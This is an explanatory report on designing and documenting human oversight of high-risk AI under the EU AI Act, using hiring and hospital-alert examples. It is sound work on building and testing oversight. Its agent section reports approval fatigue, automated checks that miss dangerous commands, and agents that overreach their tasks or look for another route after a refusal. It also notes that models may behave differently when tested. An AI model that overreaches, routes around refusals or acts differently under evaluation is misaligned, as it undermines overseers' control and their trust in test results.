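Suppose a program flags 60 percent of the people who will reoffend in each of two groups, and 60 percent of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. If half of the first group reoffend, the program wrongly flags 40 percent of the people in that group who do not. If 30 percent of the second group reoffend, the equivalent figure is 17 percent. A developer could equalise these two error rates only by letting the share of flagged people who reoffend differ between the groups, or by catching a smaller share of reoffenders in one group than in the other.

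Better displays and more attentive overseers will not settle which of these matters more, so the deployer has to choose a definition, with legal advice. The provider then has to build the displays and tests around it. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* similarly lists "normative clarity" among the conditions for oversight that is more than an illusion of control.

### Whether overseers stop a discriminatory AI

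In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, tested whether professionals prevent discrimination when they make the final decision. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 528 people in Italy and Germany first acted as applicants. For the hiring part, applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. For the lending part, they received money to invest and decided how much of the proceeds to pay back.

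The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score, and they strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which lowered accuracy in hiring from about 91 to 85 percent, although the researchers did not check either figure on separate data.

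Finally, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 worked without AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. The screen showed how the AI graded each characteristic. The researchers also told users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men with otherwise similar profiles. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about equally in all three groups.

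The participants followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one, and they followed neither closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore interpret the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Yet the AI's weak influence still reversed the direction of gender discrimination. A provider that measured only how often overseers accept recommendations would have found little over-reliance and missed the harm.

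The experiment also counts against the literal reading of Article 14(4)(b). The professionals had read a warning about the AI they were using, yet they followed the discriminatory AI as much as the fair one. However, the warning was about discrimination, not the tendency to over-rely on machines.

Participants had a financial reason to follow the AI, because their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant performed, and most would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time. But only a few euros were at stake, and the applicants' task, adding up numbers, is a poor substitute for a job. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a discriminatory AI can influence professionals than of how much it would influence them at a real employer.

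Real recruiters also have incentives. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the participants generally put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* lists fitting intentions among the conditions for effective oversight, along with the power to intervene, knowledge of the situation and self-control. By that standard, a recruiter who can override a score but sees her job as filling posts quickly may not be effective at guarding against discrimination. The retailer's provider could check this by giving recruiters their usual hiring targets during the test, so that questioning a score makes those targets harder to meet.

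### Do oversight rules protect flawed systems?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that requiring a human check on a risky algorithm, as legal scholars usually propose, can make matters worse. It surveys 41 policies that call for human oversight and finds two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies require. Second, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because a person appears to be in charge, and they let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

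For example, Wilson and colleagues point out that some protections in European data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so adding a person who clicks "confirm" may remove them. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023 by ruling that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

There is evidence that people can catch a system's mistakes. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied staff who screened calls about child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A software fault had produced some wrong risk scores, and the staff were less likely to follow those scores than correct ones, even when overriding a score required a supervisor's approval. The staff could hear the caller and look up the family's records, so they had information that did not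 depend on the score. Recruiters who see only the application that the AI has read have less to check its output against.

Other replies accept much of the criticism but draw a different conclusion. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) examines the conditions under which oversight works, rather than whether it works in general. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine argues that the law should require tests of human oversight because it succeeds in some uses and fails in others. The article reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after repeated use and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

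Tests would answer Green's criticism about overseers' ability but not the one about legitimacy, since an attentive recruiter could catch every misread date in a system that no employer should be using. Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. This suits governments better than private employers, who have no electorate to ask. But a private provider can still follow the same order, deciding whether the system would be acceptable without an overseer before designing the overseer's screen.

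### Checking groups and samples

A single application cannot reveal a discriminatory pattern, so someone has to look at many. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the full JRC report (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), recommends monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions, having overseers justify their overrides, and giving them data on their own performance and biases.

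Group statistics are the most direct way to monitor outcomes. The retailer's system proposes 30 percent of the men and 22 percent of the women, so the women's rate is 73 percent of the men's. If the system treated both groups alike, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. With only 50 women and 50 men, the system would propose 11 women and 15 men at the same rates, and a gap that size would arise by chance more than a third of the time. The retailer needs about 470 applicants of each sex to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A small employer would never have enough, but the provider could combine results from many customers.

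The retailer can use the gap to decide where to investigate, but the gap does not prove discrimination, because the men might have had more relevant experience. The retailer also needs to know each applicant's group, which is easier for sex than for ethnicity or disability. The AI Act lets providers process such sensitive data to detect bias, but only under strict conditions.

The retailer can hold all 2,000 proposals until it has compared the rates, and fix the system before anyone receives a rejection. But a benefits office that decides claims one at a time would discover the pattern only after harming people.

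Reviewing a sample of individual decisions is good for finding factual errors. If the system misreads 2 percent of applications, a random sample of 100 has an 87 percent chance of containing at least one that was misread. The reviewer should read each application before seeing the system's score, so the score does not influence the reviewer's judgement.

Reviewing a sample of decisions is much less effective at detecting discrimination. If women had been shortlisted at the same rate as men, 80 more of them would have been shortlisted. A sample of 50 of the 780 rejected women would therefore include about five who lost their place because of the gap. A reviewer couldn't identify those five from their applications, since each may have narrowly missed the mark for a reason that sounds sensible.

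Paired tests, which economists have long used to study employers, don't require a known right answer. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with names common among white Americans received about 50 percent more replies than those with names common among black Americans. Bertrand and Mullainathan didn't have to decide which applicants deserved a reply, because the test relied only on the principle that the name should make no difference.

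The provider can run thousands of such pairs through its model overnight. It can also test the overseers by giving half the recruiters an application with a woman's name and the other half the same application with a man's name. This would reveal the kind of overriding the JRC found, in which professionals changed fair recommendations to suit their own preferences. But paired tests miss indirect discrimination. The three-year career gap appears in both copies, so a model that penalises gaps would pass the test, and only the group statistics would show the effect on women.

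The retailer should also compare overrides by group, as Green suggests agencies do by race. If the recruiter reinstates 40 of the 700 rejected men but only 15 of the 780 rejected women, her oversight is widening the gap.

For decisions about people, a provider can keep the use specification, the task analysis and the rules for clear displays, as well as planted errors for factual mistakes. It has to replace the severity scale with a legal analysis of rights, and the overseer's catch rate with paired tests and group statistics. It also needs a second overseer, because the recruiter who checks applications one at a time cannot do the statistical work.

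### Outputs that nobody can list

Suppose the retailer replaces its scoring system with an assistant built on a large language model, which has learned from vast amounts of text to write and follow instructions. The assistant reads each application, summarizes it for the recruiter, answers applicants' emails and books interviews. A designer can list everything the old screen could display, but can't do the same for what the assistant might write.

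The same request may also produce different results. One summary of an application might mention a management qualification that the next leaves out. This matters for fairness as well as accuracy, because two equally qualified people could get different summaries by chance.

In November 2026, Google researchers tested how consistently 18 models answer questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that are not steaming (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). The 544 questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and related questions, the average fell to 85.8 percent. Nearly three quarters of all wrong answers came from errors in visual perception.

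These figures probably exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the test includes only questions that at least one of five models got wrong during selection. The comparison between single and consistent accuracy is still a warning against testing a system only once. It may also understate the problem for long tasks, because each question needed only one answer. If an assistant got each step right 97 percent of the time and its errors were independent, it would complete 20 steps correctly only 54 percent of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, and a good assistant may correct some of its own, so the true figure could be much higher.

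*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) contrasts this variability with flight software and reactor protection, which must respond the same way every time. It divides reliability into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that evaluators should measure the whole sequence of an assistant's actions, since most of its failures are harmless but a few may be catastrophic. An assistant might book the right interview after reading files it had no reason to open, and a test that checked only the booking would pass the assistant.

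The provider therefore has to sample the assistant's outputs as well as its users. If the assistant leaves a required qualification out of one summary in 20, generating a single summary of each application gives only a 5 percent chance of seeing the omission for that application. The provider would need 59 summaries of the same application for a 95 percent chance. In the test with recruiters, different people should see different summaries of the same application, because a result based on one summary may reflect chance features of that summary. Some models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, so good test results may not hold in use.

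The provider can still test recruiters with planted errors by storing a summary with a known mistake and showing it to all of them. Omissions are the hardest errors to catch because, as with the ward system's silent misses, nothing on the screen prompts the recruiter to look. Linking each sentence to its source in the application helps her check what the assistant wrote but not what it left out. Ordinary software could copy the required qualifications and employment dates from the application form into a fixed panel.

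ISO/TS 24971-2, the specification with the hazard table, excludes large language models and generative AI, so medical device makers have less guidance for these systems than for systems like the ward's. The provider of a hospital product that used a language model to write handover notes would still have to comply with ISO 14971 where that standard applies, but would have to work out the hazards of invented or missing text without the table.

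### Approval prompts and fatigue

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks through other software. Developers often give users control by having the agent ask permission before each action. This can produce thousands of requests, so the oversight may be weaker than it looks, even though nothing happens until a person agrees. If the retailer's assistant takes four actions for each of 2,000 applications, the recruiter has to answer 8,000 prompts, which would take about 22 hours at ten seconds each.

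Programmers have used such agents longest, and most of the evidence comes from them. Their tools are not usually high-risk systems under the AI Act, but the permission prompts work the same way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97 percent of these prompts. That figure alone proves little, because most requests are probably safe. A low override rate on the ward is ambiguous in the same way.

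The same article reports a more informative experiment. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent, and in each session replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this decline approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

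People miss rare targets more often than common ones. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent repeatedly tried to do more than its task required. Participants who had to approve actions as they arose saw seven such attempts each and approved 40 percent of them. The tasks differed from Anthropic's, but the difference in results fits that finding.

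Fatigue also leads users to switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the user could not tell from the prompt what the action would do. For instance, a request to run a program called "setup.py" looks routine whatever the program contains.

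Even an attentive user can approve each step and still permit a harmful result. The retailer's assistant may have permission to read applications and send emails. If it combines the two, it could send one applicant's medical details to another. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this problem with prompts that show the consequences of an action instead of the command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should also show whether the user could undo the action, and that irreversible actions should need extra confirmation. It warns against agents that adjust their permissions based on a user's past approvals, because those approvals may reflect habit or tiredness rather than trust.

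### What a person should approve

Anthropic responded by having a second AI check most actions. In its experiment, the automated check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that testers had seen. The programmer and writer Simon Willison accepts that this is better than constant prompts but notes that it still lets through 11 percent. Willison (2026) prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm if someone tricked the agents.

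The testers would also have added little to the check. It let through 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of them. Together they would have stopped 89.6 percent of dangerous commands, compared with 89.0 percent for the check alone. People might do better if the check filtered out the routine prompts, but a provider would have to test that before counting the person as a second safeguard. In any case, Article 14 of the AI Act would not allow the check to replace the human overseer in hiring, which the Act treats as high-risk.

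People seem to look harder at larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. This suggests that they read the plans, but some rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, so the figure does not measure how many harmful plans people catch. The retailer's recruiter could approve one plan, such as inviting 12 named applicants to interviews on Tuesday, instead of answering dozens of separate prompts.

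A plan is only useful if the agent has to keep to it. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked to do, and agents may also look for another route after a refusal. The provider therefore needs to set limits that the assistant cannot change, such as blocking access to medical information, capping the number of emails an hour and preventing the assistant from sending any rejection that the recruiter has not approved.

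Someone with the necessary expertise should write these limits. In the overreach experiment, participants who wrote their own rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who answered prompts as they arose. The rule-writing group had only 16 people in this initial sample, but a larger sample gave a similar result. The experiment does not show how well rules written by a provider's engineers would work.

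Function allocation, automatic limits and fault tree analysis remain useful for systems that write or act. Fault tree analysis still works because it starts from the harm and does not need a list of every output. A provider has to set boundaries on what the system may access instead of listing every task. It also has to repeat each test instead of running it once, and evaluators have to check every run from start to finish. The provider should ask for approval of plans and the few irreversible actions, and drop most other approval prompts.

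The stop button needs more design work here than on the ward. If the recruiter halts the assistant halfway through its plan, seven applicants may have invitations and five may not, and two may have been promised the same time. A safe state for an agent therefore includes a record of what it has already done and a way for the recruiter to finish or undo the work by hand.

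## Documenting the work as evidence of compliance

Before a provider puts a high-risk system on the market, it must draw up technical documentation showing that the system meets the AI Act's requirements, including Article 14. The provider of the retailer's hiring software assesses its own compliance, so an outsider may not read the documentation until something has gone wrong. The ward-alert system, as a medical device, would probably go to a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products before sale. Neither reader will have watched the nurses or recruiters at work, so both must judge from the documents whether oversight is effective. Citing a respected standard gives them only limited evidence that it is.

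### What following a standard proves

A system built to a harmonised standard is presumed to conform, so an authority that doubts the system has to show what is wrong with it, while a provider that follows any other standard has to show that its system complies. This presumption of conformity applies only if the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal for the law in question, however good or widely used in industry the standard is.

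IEC 62366-1 and IEC 62682 give no presumption of conformity with Article 14 because the Commission has not cited them under the AI Act. Even if it had, they would not cover the whole article, since IEC 62366-1 deals with the safety of medical devices and leaves out fundamental rights, and IEC 62682 deals with alarms in process plants. The presumption of acceptable usability in IEC 62366-1 does not bind an authority applying the AI Act, because a standards committee wrote it.

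The older standards still belong in the technical documentation. Under Annex IV of the Act, a provider that has not applied harmonised standards must describe in detail how it meets the requirements and list the other standards it used. It can therefore name IEC 62366-1 as its method for finding use errors, but it must also explain how it addressed the model errors that this method tends to miss.

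A harmonised standard can also affect who checks a product. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards to all the relevant requirements. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus amendment, lets makers of products containing high-risk AI keep this option only if they have also applied harmonised standards, or specifications adopted by the Commission, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Human oversight is one of those requirements, so manufacturers cannot use the option without a standard or specification that covers it.

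EN 18286:2026, the first standard to support the Act, sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The European trade union confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2026) reports that the draft drew 1,288 comments and failed to win enough votes in an enquiry that closed at the end of January 2026. Digital Policy Alert records that CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July and that the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October. The presumption of conformity concerns quality management, the subject of Article 17. A provider could follow EN 18286 faithfully, with a written procedure for testing nurses, and still have a system whose errors the nurses miss.

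| Document | Subject | Status | Presumption for Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62366-1 | Usability of medical devices | Published | No |
| IEC 62682 | Alarms in process plants | Published | No |
| EN 18286 | Quality management for AI providers | Cited in October 2026 | No |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight of AI | Draft | Only if the Commission cites the final version |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Guidance on human oversight of AI | Draft in final ballot in February 2026 | No |
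| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management systems | Published | No |

ISO/IEC 42105, which has the most promising title of the international documents, offers guidance on how people can control and monitor AI systems. DIN invited comments on the draft, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), until 16 February 2026. A provider can borrow ideas from it, but because it is only guidance, doing so gives no legal protection. ISO/IEC 42001 is easier to mistake for proof of compliance because organisations can obtain certificates for it. According to ETUC's newsletter, the standard's European version is not meant to become a harmonised standard under the Act.

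### The draft standard on human oversight

The draft European standard prEN 18229-3 might eventually give a presumption of conformity with Article 14. In February 2026, the drafting committee still covered human oversight, logging and transparency in a single document. By March, the Serbian standards institute's listing, *AI trustworthiness framework* (ISS, 2026), showed a separate Part 3 on transparency and human oversight. The draft that DIN released for comment on 7 August (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026) covers only human oversight. The British listing, BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, describes the standard as a set of terms, concepts, requirements and guidance, mainly for providers and not specific to any sector.

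The German enquiry closed on 7 October 2026. The committee can still change the text in response to comments, and national members may reject it, as they did the first draft of EN 18286. The Commission cited that standard about eight and a half months after its enquiry ended. At the same pace, it would cite prEN 18229-3 in June 2027, less than six months before Article 14 applies to hiring systems. This estimate is based on only one earlier case, so it is too uncertain for a provider to plan its compliance around.

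DIN sells the draft and publishes only its contents list for free. The table lists some of the headings next to the older practices they resemble.

| Heading in the draft | Similar practice in an older tradition |
|---|---|
| Reaction timeframe | Comparing time available with time required in nuclear plants |
| Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention | Protecting a nuclear plant in another way when a manual action fails its demonstration |
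| Overload and conflict | Limits on alarm rates in process plants |
| Alert-triggered intervention measures | Alarms that each have a defined response |
| Testing for automation bias | Summative evaluation and simulator tests, although neither measures how often people accept wrong outputs |
| Safe state transition | Shutting down a plant that operators can no longer control |

Anyone who thinks carefully about supervising machines is likely to consider response times and overload, so these similarities don't prove that the drafters borrowed from control rooms or medical devices. Some headings more obviously come from Article 14(4)(d), since the draft has separate entries for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, the three verbs used there.

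A provider cannot tell from the headings how strict the requirements are. "Reaction timeframe" could introduce a rule to measure the slowest responses or just a request for a written estimate. The entry on testing for automation bias begins on the same page as four other headings, so it probably has no detailed protocol with sample sizes and error rates. A provider will have to justify those choices itself, even if the draft becomes the preferred route to compliance under the law.

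Few outsiders can follow these decisions as they develop, because work on the drafts is confidential. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness. Other parts of the set are also unfinished. The draft risk management standard, which would support Article 9, went to enquiry in May, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

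### Spain's guideline

National guidance offers some help in the meantime. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), published a guide to Article 14 dated 10 December 2025. The guide came out of a regulatory sandbox, where companies and authorities work through the Act's requirements together. It is not binding, and AESIA plans to revise it as the law and the standards develop.

AESIA recommends that providers go beyond warning about automation bias and build in a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that the deployer can see whether overseers notice. In one example, a system for managing an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to reject it and enter the correct one. The deployer would use this mode before putting the system into service, and again for training.

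This is close to the planted-error test, with the advantage that the hospital's own staff take part. But AESIA sets no pass mark, number of participants or share of errors, so a hospital could show five doctors one obviously wrong dose each and fairly say it had followed the guide.

AESIA allows forced errors only in test environments because a false output in real use could cause a real mistake. This restriction would also rule out adding stored cases to the nurse's daily reviews, the method suggested earlier for monitoring the ward system. It is sensible for an insulin dose but seems too strict for a stored case that the system identifies as a test before the nurse calls anyone.

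AESIA's advice on how much a person should approve is less convincing. For high-risk uses, it generally recommends that someone validate every action, even when there are many. At the retailer, this could recreate the thousands of prompts that people soon approve without reading. A more useful recommendation is to record what the system proposed and what the person decided, so that the provider can study overrides.

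The guide ends with 32 items of documentation, 19 of them manuals. The only item on forced errors is a manual describing how the function works. None of the items records how overseers performed, so a provider could complete the list without finding out whether they catch a wrong dose.

### Tracing one risk through the file

A usability engineering file, the set of records that IEC 62366-1 requires, can supply the missing evidence. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, shows where the file fits into the AI Act's documents. Human oversight is a risk control, so the provider must implement and verify it within the risk management system under Article 9. The information the hospital needs goes into the instructions for use under Article 13, and the assessment of the oversight measures goes into the technical documentation under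 point 2(e) of Annex IV.

The table follows the alert that disappeared from the nurse's screen while she was on the telephone. The test figures are invented.

| Stage | Entry for the ward system | Place under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Use specification | One nurse works a twelve-hour shift at a central desk and also answers the telephone | Annex IV, point 1: intended purpose and user interface |
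| Scenario | During a call, a second alert pushes the first out of sight, and nobody examines the patient for two hours | Article 9: foreseeable risks |
| Control in the design | Every unanswered alert stays on the screen; after ten minutes the system also alerts a second person | Article 9: risk measures; Annex IV, point 2(e): assessment of oversight |
| Information for the hospital | Name a second person to receive these alerts on every shift | Article 13: oversight measures in the instructions for use |
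| Pass mark, set before the test | Fewer than 5 percent of nurses leave the first alert unopened for ten minutes after the call | Article 9: thresholds defined in advance |
| Test result | 1 of 93 nurses did so, which puts the true rate below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence | Annex IV, point 2(g): test reports |
| Remaining risk | The second person may be busy too | Article 9: residual risk; Article 72: monitoring after sale |

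The pass mark matters because Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined beforehand. The tests must ensure that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight under Article 14. An assessor therefore has good grounds to ask for a measured result on oversight, though no court has confirmed this reading of the two articles.

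For the man with early sepsis, the provider would leave the entry for a control at the desk empty. It would instead record the model's miss rate and the share of missed patients whom ward staff find. It would also tell the hospital, in the instructions for use, to keep up routine rounds. The hospital must follow those instructions, but they are only information, so the provider needs evidence from real hospitals that the rounds take place.

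Every entry should also name the model version it describes, so that a provider who retrains the model can see which results it may keep and which tests it has to repeat.

Smaller companies may use a simplified form for the technical documentation, and the 2026 amendment requires notified bodies to accept it. These companies still have to demonstrate compliance, so a small provider may describe its test more briefly but cannot omit it because of its size.

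### Medical devices under two laws

The ward provider must also comply with EU device law. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act and MDR regulate AI-enabled devices* explains that this law and the AI Act apply in parallel. A company that sells a device under its own name will usually be both the manufacturer under device law and the provider under the AI Act. The main difference is that device law gives users such as the hospital no regulatory duties, whereas the AI Act makes the hospital a deployer with a duty to choose competent overseers.

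Manufacturers can combine most of the paperwork. In June 2025 the Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents national device regulators, and the EU's AI Board issued joint guidance (MDCG 2025-6) on the two laws. Under it, a manufacturer builds the AI Act's requirements into its existing quality and risk management and keeps a single set of technical documentation. The ward provider could keep its usability engineering file as it is and use the last column of the table above as an index to it.

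The 2026 amendment kept medical devices under the AI Act. It moved only machinery to the group of products to which Article 14 does not apply directly, which already included aircraft. For medical devices, a single conformity assessment must now cover both the AI Act and device law. Notified bodies approved under device law may also assess the AI requirements if regulators have checked that they have the necessary competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The Commission must ask the standards bodies for documents that help manufacturers comply with both laws, and must publish guidelines on combining the two by 1 August 2027.

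A less predictable change is due a day later. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where product laws already protect people at least as well as particular articles of the AI Act. It may then limit those articles, including Article 14, for the products concerned, as long as overall protection does not fall. Device law already requires manufacturers to reduce use errors, but this is not equivalent to Article 14, though a manufacturer might argue that it is. In the case of the man with sepsis, for example, nobody made a use error. Device risk management would still require the provider to deal with the missed score, but not necessarily to equip a person to notice it.

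A system already on sale may avoid the requirements for longer. If the provider sells the first unit of the ward system before 2 August 2028, the requirements apply to that unit and later units of the same model only once the provider significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

A separate Commission proposal to revise device law, COM(2025) 1023, could change much more. It was published on 16 December 2025, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, and would remove AI devices from most of the AI Act, according to Hogan Lovells. Unless device law acquired similar rules, the hospital would lose its legal duty to choose competent overseers, and the provider could no longer rely on that duty.

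TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing organisations, warned against this exit in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026). Its members earn money from certification, but its concern about new risks to patients is still reasonable. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the European Parliament would vote on the proposal in December. The Council must also agree before the proposal becomes law.

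Hogan Lovells advises manufacturers to design for the current oversight requirements in the meantime, and expects the principle to remain relevant whatever happens. This is sound advice for the ward provider because wrong scores would still be a hazard under ISO 14971, so most of the evidence in its file would still be useful even if the references to Articles 13 and 14 became obsolete.

### Warning signs for an assessor

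A long file can still contain little evidence about oversight. These signs should prompt further questions:

- Training or a line in the manual is the only control for a serious risk.
- The user test contained no wrong outputs. It may show that nurses can operate the screen, but not that they question a score.
- The participants were unlike the real overseers. Perhaps the provider's own staff or senior doctors took the place of desk nurses, or everyone had finished training an hour before.
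- The planted errors were absurd, or so frequent that participants came to expect them.
- The pass mark has no date, or a date after the test.
- The report gives 300 judgments as the sample size when 15 people made them.
- The response time is an average from a quiet room, with one alert at a time.
- Every risk scenario begins with a mistake by the overseer, so the analysis leaves out wrong outputs that nobody could have noticed.
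- The safety argument assumes two nurses at the desk, but the instructions for use do not mention staffing.
- The test used an earlier version of the model, and nobody has explained why the result still applies.
- The provider offers a certificate for its management system when the assessor asks for test results.

None of these signs alone proves that oversight fails. A small provider may have good reason to rely on training, for example if no design change would remove the risk. But the assessor should choose which risks to examine, because a provider will naturally present the ones it has documented best. The assessor could pick a serious error from the model's own test data, such as a low score for a patient who later died, and ask the provider to show who could have noticed it, how much time they had, and how often people in that position noticed such errors.
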